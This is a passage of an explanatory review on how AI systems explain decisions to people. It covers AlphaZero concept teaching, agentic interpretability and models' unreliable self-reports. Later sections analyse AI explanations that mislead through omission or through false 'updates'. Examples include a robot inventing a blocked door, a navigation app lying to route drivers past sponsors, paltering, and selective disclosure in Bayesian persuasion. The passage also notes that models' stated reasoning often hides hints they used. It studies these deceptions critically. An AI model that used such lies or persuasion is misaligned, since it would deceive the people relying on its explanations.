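2. They ran AlphaZero's games and games by human grandmasters through the network, and checked which games allowed a better reconstruction of the direction v. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games did better, which removed another 27.1 percent of the remainder.

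Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would remain. The human games serve as the mental model, but they represent what strong players generally know rather than what any of the four participants knew.

In one position that illustrates a concept, White's queen and rooks are aimed at a weakened black king, and most players would capture a pawn with the rook and continue the attack. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen to White's back rank and starts moving its pieces to the other side of the board. The plan is slow and gives Black a chance to regroup, but no other plan keeps White's advantage.

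All four participants were current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each round. They first solved a set of puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

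| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept because it involved only four people and the puzzles may have varied in difficulty. They also say the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves, though they think players at this level do that anyway.

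The study can't rule this out because it had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero games. If such a group had improved just as much, the gain would have come from getting used to AlphaZero's style. The researchers did make this kind of comparison when they taught the weaker version of AlphaZero. A copy trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games learned much less than the one trained on positions chosen for the concept.

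It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. One of them went from solving none to solving two of the four puzzles for a concept that involves unusual long-term sacrifices. Schut and colleagues describe this concept in words, but warn that their description may be incomplete and that it is not obvious what the puzzles have in common. The grandmasters may have learned the concept, or a rougher idea that leads to some of the same moves.

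### A language model that models its user

Unlike AlphaZero, which the grandmasters couldn't question, a language model can hold a conversation. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose using this ability in interpretability research, which tries to understand how neural networks work, usually by examining what happens inside them. In their approach, called agentic interpretability, the network builds a mental model of the user over several turns of conversation and uses it to help the user build a better mental model of the network. It also takes the initiative, for example by clearing up a confusion that the user hasn't mentioned.

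The model of the user can be implicit, as in a system that remembers that someone has never heard of gravitational waves and explains things accordingly. It can also be an explicit record of what the user has understood and where they are confused, which would be closer to the mental models used in planning. Kim and colleagues argue that a system with neither has to guess what the user needs or explain everything at length.

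They describe three possible uses:

- A model trained on the full history of a software project could work out what its developers don't know, and point out patterns they have missed.
- A chess tutor built on AlphaZero could discover that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play, and set puzzles just beyond the player's current ability. It might need new words for concepts that have no human name.
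- Researchers could alter parts of a network while asking it to explain the effects, much as surgeons talk to patients during awake brain surgery.

The broader hope is that people will keep up with systems that increasingly contain knowledge people lack. All three examples are hypothetical, and Kim and colleagues report no experiment.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a conversation may miss important behaviour, because it covers only what comes up, and that a deceptive model could use it to mislead. For high-stakes safety work, they recommend methods that inspect the network directly. They think altering a network during a conversation could expose a deceptive one, because it would have to keep its story consistent with changes the researchers can observe. But this assumes that the researchers understand the changes well enough to recognise a false account of them. They also warn that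 a system's picture of its user can affect its behaviour in subtle and unwanted ways.

This method is harder to evaluate than the others because the user's replies are part of the explanation. Two people will have different conversations, and one person might have a different conversation each time. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models in place of users during development. For the actual evaluation, they propose checking whether people can predict the system's behaviour on new inputs, which a later section discusses. They also suggest ending each conversation with a written summary that other people can check.

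In planning, an explanation is complete once the listener can find no better plan. Agentic interpretability has no such stopping point, so the conversation will probably end when the user feels satisfied, which is much weaker evidence that they have understood.

### When there is no model to check against

A teacher also has to know the subject, but Kim and colleagues write that "models do not know why they behave as they do". They compare models to native speakers, who produce fluent sentences but struggle to explain the grammar. Every method in this section needs a representation of the AI, and the further the method is from planning, the less that representation resembles a list of reasons.

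| Method | What represents the AI | What represents the listener | What the listener receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | facts about the task | another set of such facts | corrections |
| Logic | statements | another set of statements | statements to add and drop |
| Bayesian teaching | its label for an image | a similar neural network | examples and saliency maps |
| AlphaZero study | a direction in its internal activity | games by human grandmasters | puzzles and their solutions |
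| Agentic interpretability | mainly its own answers | the conversation, or a record of it | more conversation |

In planning, the rule that every correction must match the AI's model is easy to enforce because a program can look up each fact. The logical version allows the same check.

The only target of Bayesian teaching is the AI's label. Its formula would count teaching as a success even if the learner reached the right label through a wrong idea of how the AI works, for example that it calls every building with something on its roof a flagpole. In the AlphaZero study, the direction v comes from inside the network, but people supply the words that describe it.

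With a language model, the obvious substitute for R is the model's own account of its reasons. This would work if the model had privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outsider could not get by watching its behaviour. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) finds the evidence mixed. A model trained to predict its own behaviour seemed to draw on such information. But when researchers planted hints about the answer in a prompt, models used the hints, and their written reasoning mentioned them only a minority of the time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes another negative result, in which models guessed their own sampling temperature (which controls how random their answers are) no better than they guessed that of other models.

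Training might improve these reports. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) investigates whether training can fix explanations that are plausible but unrelated to the computation behind a model's answer. In *Introspective Coupling* (2026), researchers trained models to explain their own behaviour, using fixed explanations as targets. The models' behaviour then drifted, and their explanations described the new behaviour better than the targets did.

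*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) followed a model as it learned to make a certain kind of decision. Partway through training, the model's decisions had a correlation of 0.82 with the correct ones, but its descriptions of its own behaviour had a correlation of only 0.25 with what it did. Later, the first correlation had risen to 0.92 and the second to 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to describe itself. A user who saw only the decisions would have noticed a modest improvement, but could not have known that the descriptions had gone from mostly unreliable to fairly good.

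Suppose a neural network picks the driver's route and explains that the bridge is closed. This also implies that the closure is why the network avoided the bridge. The driver can check whether the bridge is closed, but nobody can look up the network's reason. If the network's own account takes the place of R, comparing the explanation with R only shows that the network has given the same account twice. In planning, an update is false if the AI's model contradicts it. Here, that rule would accept an explanation that is true of the world but false about the AI.

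Engineers can partly make up for this by changing the network's input so that the bridge is open and checking whether the network still picks the ring road. If it does, the closure was not needed to produce that choice. If the route changes, the closure probably mattered, at least for this journey at this time of day. But each test covers one correction to one decision, while a planner can compare every fact in two models at once. The driver who asked the question also usually can't run the network again with a different input.

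## When a minimal explanation misleads

Anyone with access to a planner's model can check its explanations, because the planner's reasons are facts that a program can look up. But an explanation can mislead even if the planner's model is accurate, its estimate of the listener is right, and every correction it gives is true. A minimal explanation contains only what the listener needs to accept one plan and leaves their other false beliefs in place.

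In *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati describe several ways explanation software could deceive people. Most would require a programmer to build in the deception deliberately. The exception they identify is leaving things out to keep an explanation short, which the standard algorithms already do.

### Facts that come to light later

As the Fetch example showed, a listener who has accepted the robot's plan may reject it again on learning another true fact about the robot. Chakraborti and Kambhampati give a second example, in which a supervisor outside a damaged building asks a robot for a photograph of the swimming pool. The robot plans a roundabout route and explains that rubble blocks the direct ones in two places. The supervisor accepts this. Later he notices that a wall beside the pool has collapsed, and asks why the robot didn't come in that way. That area is blocked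 too, but the robot hadn't said so.

A monotonic explanation would have prevented the second question. In this example it would have been no longer, since it also consists of two corrections. But a search that stops at the first complete explanation of the smallest size may return a different one.

The omission does little harm here because the supervisor can ask again. If he couldn't contact the robot, he might decide its plan was a mistake and cancel it.

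### A false belief that spoils another decision

The definition of a complete explanation concerns only the AI's plan. But listeners also make their own plans, and Chakraborti and Kambhampati point out that listeners will base these on a mental model that is only partly true. The two researchers don't give a worked example, but the two Fetch models are small enough to work one out by hand. The derivation below is not from the published papers.

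As before, the listener doesn't know at first that moving requires a tucked hand (*hand*) and a lowered torso (*torso*), or that tucking the arm also lowers the torso (*tuck*). Suppose they hear an explanation and then direct the robot through the same block-carrying job. The table shows the shortest plan they would come up with and what would happen if the robot tried it.

| Corrections accepted | Mistakes left | The listener's own best plan | Result |
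|---|---|---|---|
| *hand* | 2 | pick up, tuck, move, put down | works |
| *hand*, *torso* | 1 | pick up, tuck, crouch, move, put down | works, with a wasted step |
| *hand*, *tuck* | 1 | pick up, tuck, move, put down | works |
| *torso*, *tuck* | 1 | pick up, tuck, move, put down | works |
| | | or pick up, crouch, move, put down | fails |
| all three | 0 | pick up, tuck, move, put down | works |

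Even after hearing the published monotonic explanation, *torso* and *tuck*, the listener still thinks crouching is as good as tucking. The listener may therefore choose the crouching plan, which leaves the arm out, and the robot could topple over.

The other monotonic explanation, *hand* and *tuck*, also leaves one mistake, but the listener's plan works. The two explanations are the same length and leave the same number of mistakes, so neither measure is a reason to choose the safer one. Even the single correction *hand*, which leaves two mistakes, is enough for the listener to direct the robot safely.

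The failure depends on tucking and crouching having the same cost. If crouching had a lower cost, the listener would think the crouching plan was better than the robot's, and *torso* and *tuck* would no longer be a complete explanation. If crouching had a higher cost, the listener would choose to tuck. A complete explanation guarantees that the robot's plan is one of the best in the listener's mental model, but not that the plans tied with it would work.

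For some jobs, *torso* and *tuck* is a safer explanation than *hand* and *tuck*. Suppose the robot starts with its arm already tucked and its torso raised. A listener who has heard *hand* and *tuck* doesn't know about the torso and will tell the robot to move at once, which fails. A listener who has heard *torso* and *tuck* will lower the torso first, and either way of doing so works. Which explanation is safer depends on the listener's next task, and the algorithm has no information about that.

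### What people infer from silence

An explanation can also create a false belief by leaving something out. One of Grice's rules of conversation, the maxim of quantity, is that speakers should be as informative as the conversation requires. *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption* compares this maxim with several later theories of communication and finds that they all predict that listeners routinely assume a speaker is being informative enough and interpret what they hear accordingly.

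Suppose the driver asks only "why not the bridge?", and the app answers that the bridge is closed. The tunnel is closed as well. The driver was unsure about the tunnel and gave it a 50 percent chance of being open. He assumes that the app would have mentioned a closed tunnel nine times out of ten. Since it didn't, his probability that the tunnel is open rises to

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.91.

The app has told him nothing false, but he is now fairly confident of something false that he was unsure about before. If he knew that the app mentions only what it needs to answer the question, he would infer nothing from its silence and stay at 50 percent. The algorithm predicts that his beliefs will be H + E, his earlier beliefs with only the bridge corrected, so it would miss this change.

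Some of the clearest experiments on this kind of inference are with children. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011), in *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, gave 85 preschoolers a toy made of coloured pipes with four hidden functions. It could squeak, light up and play music, and it contained a mirror. The children saw one of four introductions:

- In the taught group, the experimenter said she would show how her toy worked, and made it squeak.
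- In the interrupted group, she did the same, then said she had to stop because she had forgotten to write something down.
- In the accidental group, she pretended to have just found the toy and to make it squeak by chance.
- In the last group, she only showed them the toy.

She then left each child to play.

| | Taught | Interrupted | Accidental | No demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other functions found, out of 3 | 0.72 | 1.30 | 1.20 | 1.15 |
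| Kinds of action tried | 4.00 | 5.30 | 5.90 | 6.15 |
| Share of playing time spent on the squeaker | 68% | 53% | 38% | – |
| Seconds of play | 119 | 180 | 133 | 206 |

The taught children explored less and found less than the other groups, including children who had seen no demonstration. The taught and interrupted groups saw the same demonstration, so its content can't explain the difference between them. According to Bonawitz and colleagues, the taught children reasonably inferred that a helpful teacher who knew the toy would show everything it did, so a function she didn't show probably didn't exist. Children whose teacher was interrupted had less reason to infer this, because she might have gone on to show more. The statistical tests compared the taught group with the other three groups combined, so the evidence for a difference between any two groups is weaker.

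In a second experiment, children also explored less after overhearing a lesson for another child, but not after overhearing one for an adult. This fits the same account, since another child probably knows about as much as they do, while an adult knows more. It also suggests a risk for explanations tailored to one person. A colleague who reads the explanation and assumes it suits someone with their knowledge may also treat its omissions as information.

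The effect seems to depend on someone choosing what to show, not just on a teacher being present. Zsoldos and Király (2025), in *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, found that an adult's teaching manner did not restrict preschoolers' exploration if the adult let them discover for themselves how a toy worked.

People may also lose trust in a teacher when they know what the lesson left out. Gweon, Pelton and colleagues (2014), in *Sins of omission*, let six- and seven-year-olds explore a toy until they knew everything it did. The children then watched a puppet teach another puppet about the toy by demonstrating only its wind-up mechanism. Children whose toy had three other functions rated the teacher as much less helpful, by about 1.1 standard deviations, than children whose toy had no others. *The whole truth*, from MIT News, describes a follow-up experiment in which the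 same teacher demonstrated one function of a new toy. Children who had seen the incomplete lesson explored the new toy much more thoroughly than those who had seen the complete one.

To notice an omission, a learner has to know something about what the teacher could have said. In *Order Matters*, Gweon and Asaba (2018) repeated the rating task with two teachers, one of whom left out three functions. Children aged six and seven gave that teacher a lower rating whichever teacher they saw first. Children aged four and five did so only if they had seen the fully informative teacher first. All of these children knew about the missing functions before the lesson began, but the driver doesn't know that the tunnel is closed, so he can't tell that the explanation left it out. He may find out when he reaches the barrier, and after that he may suspect that the app is withholding something even when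 there is nothing more to tell.

### How people revise their beliefs

Model reconciliation assumes that a listener who hears a correction will make exactly that change and keep all their other beliefs. *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?* reports three online experiments, with 62, 60 and 60 participants, on how people respond to information that contradicts their beliefs.

In the simplest problems, participants started with a general rule (worried people find it hard to concentrate) and a fact (a certain person is worried). They then learned something that contradicted these, such as that this person was concentrating well, and could restore consistency by giving up the rule or the fact. In the first experiment, they explained the contradiction in their own words, and 83 percent of the explanations that the researchers could classify changed or rejected a rule. In the second, participants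 received an explanation, supposedly from a trustworthy source, and chose which beliefs to keep, alter or discard. One such explanation was that people with good coping strategies can concentrate despite being worried. The researchers classed 86 percent of these revisions as non-minimal, which again mostly meant changing a rule.

These two figures don't show that people change more beliefs than they need to. The researchers count giving up a rule as the larger change because a rule applies to many cases, but they acknowledge that a standard theory of belief revision would accept either choice. The explanations in the second experiment also described exceptions to rules, so it isn't surprising that people revised the rules.

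The third experiment is more informative. The researchers replaced each general rule with four statements about specific cases and added an extra fact, so they could count how many statements people changed.

| Problem | Changes needed | Average changes made | Revisions that went further than needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rule | 1 | 2.14 | 72% |
| Two rules, one contradicted | 1 | 2.87 | 65% |
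| Two rules, both contradicted | at most 2 | 3.81 | 64% |

People here changed their beliefs more than consistency required, but the extra changes may have been sensible. If coping strategies let one worried person concentrate, they might do the same for others, so it's reasonable to become less sure about the others too. The study suggests that people use an explanation to reconsider related beliefs, which the algorithm doesn't predict, but it doesn't show that they revise their beliefs badly.

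This can spoil an explanation that should have worked. Suppose the driver hears that the bridge is closed, wonders why, and decides that the river must have flooded. He concludes that the riverside stretch of the ring road is under water too. In fact the bridge is closed because a crew is repainting it. The correction was true, but it led him to abandon a true belief about the ring road, and the app's route now looks impossible to him.

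A monotonic explanation would not prevent this, because monotonicity covers what happens when the listener learns more true facts, but not when they give up true beliefs. The search also can't add "the ring road is clear" to the explanation. Its edits only remove differences between the driver's model and the app's, and the two models matched on the ring road before the explanation.

### Why not explain everything?

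People normally leave things out when they explain something to each other, as Miller's review found. Chakraborti and colleagues defend this with the example of physics teaching, where pupils learn Newton's laws at school and hear about relativity only at college. This works because Newton's laws are accurate enough for nearly every practical problem a school pupil will face. The example supports leaving out facts that won't affect the listener's decisions, but a search for the shortest explanation doesn't check whether the omitted facts will affect them.

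There are also good reasons not to tell people what they already know. Gweon, Shafto and Schulz, in *Development of Children's Sensitivity to Overinformativeness in Learning and Teaching*, found that children between five and seven preferred an exhaustive demonstration of a toy when the learner knew nothing about it, but a selective one when the learner already knew enough to work out the rest. Telling people everything can also make an explanation very long. One of Vasileiou and colleagues' logical explanations had 708 statements even after their program made it as short as possible.

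Another defence is that the listener can always ask for more. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that an explanation could take several steps, with the user naming further alternatives after each answer. This works for the supervisor who notices the collapsed wall, but less well for someone who assumes the first answer is complete and so has no reason to ask another question.

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, tested how much a system should explain. Their song recommender first chose artists by finding the 15 people whose taste was most similar to the user's, out of about 200,000 listeners to an online music service. It then chose songs using 100 decision trees, which are branching sets of rules.

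The researchers varied the explanation's soundness (how truthfully it described the system) and its completeness (how much of the system it described). "Coverage" is a clearer name for completeness here, because a complete explanation in planning can leave out most of the AI's model. For low soundness, they replaced the 100 trees with a single rule about one feature of the song. For low coverage, they showed only five of the similar listeners and left out the overview of how the system worked.

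The 17 participants had no background in computer science. After each song, a researcher asked them why they thought the system had recommended it, and their score depended on how many correct and incorrect statements they made about the system.

| Soundness | Coverage | Understanding | Trust in the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | three of the four best scores | mostly the highest |
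| medium | medium | mostly near the bottom | in between |
| high | low | among the worst | higher than with low soundness |
| low | high | second-best average | the three lowest ratings |

Kulesza and colleagues had expected the fullest explanations to overwhelm people and the medium ones to do best. But each group had only four or five people, so these results are only suggestive. The comparison with model reconciliation is also loose. A minimal explanation is true and has low coverage, but the study's low-coverage explanations weren't chosen to correct what participants believed, and they still included complicated decision trees. The study suggests that making every statement true isn't enough, but it doesn't show that short, well-targeted explanations fail.

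It also complicates the idea that people take anything an explanation leaves out to be absent. Every participant assumed at some point that the system used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though they all had a full list of its inputs. One person read the list several times and still asked whether the system considered the lyrics. These adults filled the gaps with their own ideas about how a music recommender would work, perhaps because they did not think of the explanation as coming from a helpful teacher who had chosen what to tell them. A designer can't assume that users will treat what is left out as absent, or that they will fill it in themselves.

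People were also poor at judging what was missing. They rated both how accurate the explanations were and whether they included everything important, and the two ratings differed by only 1.5 points on average on a 21-point scale. People given inaccurate explanations that left little out wrongly thought a lot was missing.

How a system presents details may matter as much as how many it gives. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* compares summaries with detailed explanations shown all at once or in stages. Showing all the details at once overloaded people. People who could open the details step by step took in much more than those given summaries, and reported about the same mental effort. Participants found summaries more comfortable, but this doesn't show that the summaries told them enough.

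### Choosing what to leave out

Monotonic explanations still hold when the listener learns more facts, and in the 2017 experiments they were at most a few corrections longer than minimally complete ones. They don't prevent mistakes in the listener's other decisions, as the Fetch example shows, or wrong inferences from what the explanations leave out.

The search allows each edit its own weight, so a designer could also base the weights on the consequences of leaving a mistake uncorrected. Suppose *hand* has a weight of 0.5 because a mistake about the arm is dangerous, while *torso* and *tuck* have a weight of 1 each. Then *hand* and *tuck* total 1.5, *torso* and *tuck* total 2, and a search for the monotonic explanation with the lowest total weight would choose *hand* and *tuck*, which works for the original job.

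But lowering a correction's weight only affects the choice among corrections that could justify the plan. If a dangerous mistake has nothing to do with the plan, the search won't correct it, however low the weight. The designer would have to add a penalty for leaving it uncorrected. Fixed weights also don't account for how corrections interact. Someone who knows only *hand* directs the robot well, but if they also learn *torso* and not *tuck*, they waste a step.

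A more direct remedy is to test the listener's other likely decisions before choosing an explanation. For each task t that the listener may face, the program would work out which plan they would choose in H + E, and then simulate that plan in R. The expected loss from an explanation E is

the sum, over all tasks t, of P(t) × the extra cost in R of the plan they would choose,

with a large but finite penalty if the plan fails. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the listener will have to move a block without help, and that a fall is as bad as 100 extra steps. After hearing *torso* and *tuck*, they pick the crouching plan half the time, so the expected loss is 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 10 steps. After *hand* and *tuck*, it is zero. Adding *hand* to the published explanation would also bring it to zero, which is probably worth one more sentence.

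Simulating a plan is quick, but finding every plan the listener might consider best takes longer. The program must also predict what the listener will do. Caglar's kitchen assistant avoids part of this problem by waiting until the person starts to act, then warning them if their plan is likely to fail. An assistant could leave some mistakes out of its explanation and warn about them later, provided it will still be there and the person can still turn back.

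Finally, the system could tell people that it has left something out. The best evidence for this comes from the children in the interrupted group, who kept exploring because they had a sign that the lesson was unfinished. *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit* also argues that teachers can offset the effect of instruction on exploration by making their intentions clear. The app could tell the driver that another road he might try is closed too, and let him ask which one, but it would need some idea of which roads he might try. It could instead warn him that there may be other closures, without predicting his route, but he will probably stop noticing the warning if it comes with every answer.

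## How belief correction becomes persuasion

The misleading explanations in the previous section were all consistent with the AI's model. The search algorithms guarantee this by making only changes that bring the listener's mental model closer to the AI's. If a programmer removes this restriction, the same algorithms can produce false explanations, which meet the algorithms' criteria as well as true ones do.

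That standard is the condition for a complete explanation, C(π, H + E) = C\*(H + E). It contains the plan π, the mental model H and the update E, but not the AI's model R. Only two separate requirements involve R: every edit in E must bring H closer to R, and π must be optimal in R. Chakraborti and Kambhampati drop these requirements one at a time.

### Updates that don't have to be true

In the swimming-pool example from the previous section, all the direct paths from the engine room to the pool go through the same door, and rubble blocks them in two places. When the supervisor asks about the roundabout route, the robot could answer in several ways.

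| Answer | Corrections | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Rubble blocks the direct paths in two places. | 2 | yes |
| There is no door between the engine room and the pool. | 1 | no |
| Rubble blocks that door. | 1 | no |
| There is a Wumpus (a monster from an early computer game) in that area. | 1 | no |

A supervisor who believes any one of these answers can find no better plan, so all four are complete explanations. The last three are false updates, meaning they contradict the AI's own model. They are shorter because one false statement about the door or the area around it rules out every direct path, while the true explanation has to mention each obstacle. In general, a search that allows false updates also allows all the true ones, so its shortest explanation is never longer than the shortest true one.

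Allowing false corrections gives the robot more possible explanations to search. Suppose the robot's model and the supervisor's contain 25 facts each and share 20 of them. They differ in ten facts, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of true corrections. If the robot may add or remove any of the 30 facts that occur in either model, there are 2³⁰ sets, or about a billion. Chakraborti and Kambhampati's upper limit is higher, 2⁵⁰ in this example, because their formula counts the shared facts twice. A Wumpus is in neither model, so the robot would also need a way to invent things. Chakraborti and Kambhampati suggest borrowing from programs that write stories, which use databases of related words to come up with plausible additions.

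They conclude that telling the truth is computationally easier than lying. But the figures describe the whole search space, and a search that tries small updates first may cover very little of it. Such a search needs at most 31 tests to find a one-edit lie among 30 facts, but up to 56 to find two true corrections among ten differences. When a lie is much shorter than the truth, the program may well find it sooner, so the size of the search space does little to protect listeners.

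### A plan that doesn't have to be good

The robot's plan in this example really is the best one, and the lie only shortens the explanation. But once updates can be false, the method can also justify a bad plan. Chakraborti and Kambhampati define a persuasion process that takes only the mental model H and the decision π as inputs, without the AI's own model of the task. It can output any model in which π is optimal.

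Suppose the bridge is open and would get the driver home in 20 minutes, but the navigation app's company earns money when drivers take the ring road past a sponsor's petrol stations. The app can make the ring road look best by reporting that the bridge is closed. An honest app would give the same message if the bridge really were closed, and the equation holds in both cases.

The app can sometimes defend a bad route without telling the driver anything false. Suppose the bridge is closed and the tunnel is open, but the driver believes the reverse. The tunnel would take 25 minutes and the ring road 34. If the app truthfully tells him that the bridge is closed but doesn't correct his belief about the tunnel, the ring road will seem to him like the best route.

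Requiring monotonic explanations would rule this out. True corrections can form a monotonic explanation only if the plan is optimal in R, because the driver's mental model is the same as R once he has heard every true correction. The ring road is not optimal in R. An inspector with access to the app's model could therefore use monotonicity to detect this kind of persuasion. The driver can't, because he only hears the sentence about the bridge.

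### Two meanings of "lie of omission"

Chakraborti and Kambhampati call the denial of the door a lie of omission, because it leaves out something in the robot's model. They call the invented rubble and the Wumpus lies of commission. The first term is confusing, because a lie of omission usually means keeping quiet about something, not denying it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the most widely accepted definition of a lie as a statement made by someone who doesn't believe it, with the intention that someone else will. By this definition, saying that there is no door is a lie. Keeping quiet is not, because it involves no statement, although some writers count withholding information with intent to deceive. Sreedharan and colleagues use the same phrase for two different things in one chapter, first for a minimal explanation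 that relies on the listener's false beliefs and then for a lie that removes facts from the model. It is clearer to call the denial of the door a false update and the driver's mistake about the tunnel an uncorrected belief.

The encyclopedia also calls what the app does in the tunnel case paltering, which is making a true statement that is meant to mislead. For example, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, which is true, but she went on a date with him the night before.

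### What people think of white lies

Chakraborti and Kambhampati, in *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?* (2019), asked 147 people about cases like the swimming pool. Participants imagined two teammates searching a building after an earthquake, one of whom asks the other to explain a roundabout route. Communication is limited. The true explanation has to list several piles of rubble, but falsely saying that a certain door is blocked would explain the route in one message. Participants rated on a five-point scale whether giving the false explanation was fine.

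| Participants | Who gives the false explanation | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| 49 | the participant | a human teammate |
| 50 | a robot | its human teammate |
| 48 | the participant | a robot teammate |

Agreement was the most common response in all three groups. Approval was highest, at about 60 percent, when the recipient was a robot. When the researchers then added that the teammate would probably find out afterwards, participants no longer approved overall if the recipient was human, but they still did if it was a robot.

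Participants were more evenly divided over a different kind of deception, in which one teammate falsely reports that an area has already been searched so that the other will search somewhere else. One group agreed with this and another disagreed, and it made little difference who was deceiving whom or whether the truth would come out. The combined answers to all the scenarios showed the same split, with few people in the middle. Participants gave almost identical answers about people deceiving people and robots deceiving people, so they don't seem to have held robots to a different standard from humans, but they were more willing to deceive a robot.

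The survey also asked about an explanation that was true but had played no part in choosing the route: two parts of the building don't connect on the upper part of the map. Only 15 percent of participants with a human teammate objected, and more than half approved. Approval was about 10 percentage points higher when a robot gave the explanation and 20 points higher when a robot received it. Many people don't seem to mind if an explanation misrepresents how the explainer reached a decision, as long as it is correct about the building.

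These answers are weak evidence about how people would react to a real robot. *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (2018), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the participants were online workers paid a dollar each. None of them had relied on an explanation and then found out it was false. The statement they rated also included a justification for the lie, that the untrue information "achieves the purpose of the explanation more effectively". In the scenario, this was assumed to be true, and the lie had no bad consequences.

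Sreedharan and colleagues read the survey as showing that lay people are at least open to deception when it is guaranteed to help the team. But they question whether a robot can guarantee that, since it may have a faulty sensor or have overlooked something, and a lie based on a mistake could do harm that nobody anticipated. They think people might judge a robot that lied much more harshly than one that made an honest mistake. The drop in approval when the lie would be discovered is another reason for caution, because people who work with a robot for months will probably catch some of its lies.

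### A listener who compares explanations with the evidence

The persuasion process assumes that listeners believe whatever they hear, but a supervisor with a recent photograph of the door would not accept that there is no door. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) describes a listener who is harder to convince. The persuader can't change the evidence, which everyone already knows, but can propose a new way to interpret it. An interpretation specifies how likely the evidence would be in each possible state of the world.

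Let h be the known evidence, d the listener's current interpretation and m the one that the persuader proposes. The listener adopts m if

P(h | m) ≥ P(h | d),

where both probabilities are averages over what the listener believed before seeing the evidence. In other words, the new interpretation has to make the evidence at least as unsurprising as the old one did.

In their main example, an investor is deciding whether to back an entrepreneur whose first two startups failed and whose next three succeeded. The investor initially treats every success rate between 0 and 100 percent as equally likely, and correctly assumes that the same rate applied to all five startups. The persuader, who wants the investor to invest, proposes that the success rate changed after the second startup, so only the last three count.

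| | All five startups count | Only the last three count |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance that the next one succeeds | 4/7 = 57% | 4/5 = 80% |
| Probability of the known record | 1/60 = 1.7% | 1/3 × 1/4 = 8.3% |

The record is five times as probable under the false interpretation as under the true one, so the investor adopts the false one. The persuader invents no facts about the startups, but gains an advantage by seeing the results before choosing where to draw the line.

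This test limits what a persuader can achieve. Suppose Pat thinks a managed fund has a 20 percent chance of being good and will invest only if that chance rises to at least 50 percent. The fund had high returns last year. Pat believes 75 percent of good funds and 25 percent of bad ones have such returns, so the probability of high returns is 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.35. After seeing the returns, Pat puts the chance that the fund is good at (0.2 × 0.75) / 0.35, or about 43 percent, and doesn't invest.

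A broker might claim that only good funds ever have high returns. Under that claim, high returns would have a probability of only 20 percent, less than the 35 percent under Pat's own interpretation, so Pat would reject it. If the broker instead claims that all good funds and 18.75 percent of bad ones have high returns, the probability is exactly 35 percent. Pat accepts this, concludes that the fund is good with a probability of 0.2 / 0.35 = 57 percent, and invests. No interpretation that Pat would accept can raise this probability further, because the new probability of any state can't exceed its old probability divided by P(h | d). People are therefore easiest to persuade when their own interpretation explains the evidence badly.

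The broker has a second client, Oscar, who gives the fund a 40 percent chance of being good and thinks that 64 percent of all funds have high returns. Oscar will accept the message that all good funds and 40 percent of bad ones have high returns, which is enough to make him invest. If Pat hears the same message, she accepts it too, but her estimate falls to 0.2 / 0.52 = 38 percent. The broker can persuade both clients by sending each a private message, but not with any single public message.

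An AI system that estimates what each listener believes can leave out what the listener already knows, but a dishonest system can use the same estimate to find a claim the listener will accept. Requiring the system to give everyone the same explanation, as in the conformant explanations described earlier, would make persuasion harder but would also make honest explanations longer.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam's listener never thinks of an alternative interpretation and doesn't allow for the persuader's interests, or for the persuader having chosen the interpretation after seeing the evidence. Their main results remain similar when they make the listener more sceptical of biased advice. Adding a second persuader with the opposite interest doesn't bring the listener to the truth either. If the investor is open to any interpretation, the two persuaders end up proposing ones that make the record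 look inevitable, and the investor returns to the original estimate of 50 percent even though the record was informative.

### A rational listener and an honest report

A listener who avoids all of these mistakes can still be influenced. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) consider a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants the right verdict. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides what to investigate but must by law report the full result. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and why, and she updates her beliefs perfectly. She convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50 percent.

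Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30 percent of defendants. The prosecutor gets the most convictions from an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. The results for 100 defendants are as follows.

| | Points to guilt | Points to innocence |
|---|---|---|
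| 30 guilty | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent | 30 | 40 |

When the investigation points to guilt, the probability that the defendant is guilty is 30/60, just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60 percent of defendants while knowing that 70 percent are innocent, which gives the prosecutor twice as many convictions as full disclosure would. Her verdict is right in 70 cases out of 100, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without seeing any evidence.

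An AI could do the same by choosing which checks to run or which details of a case to show. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) uses these terms to analyse which features to reveal to a human decision-maker. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) applies the theory to language models and points out that the persuader's best strategy is often partial transparency.

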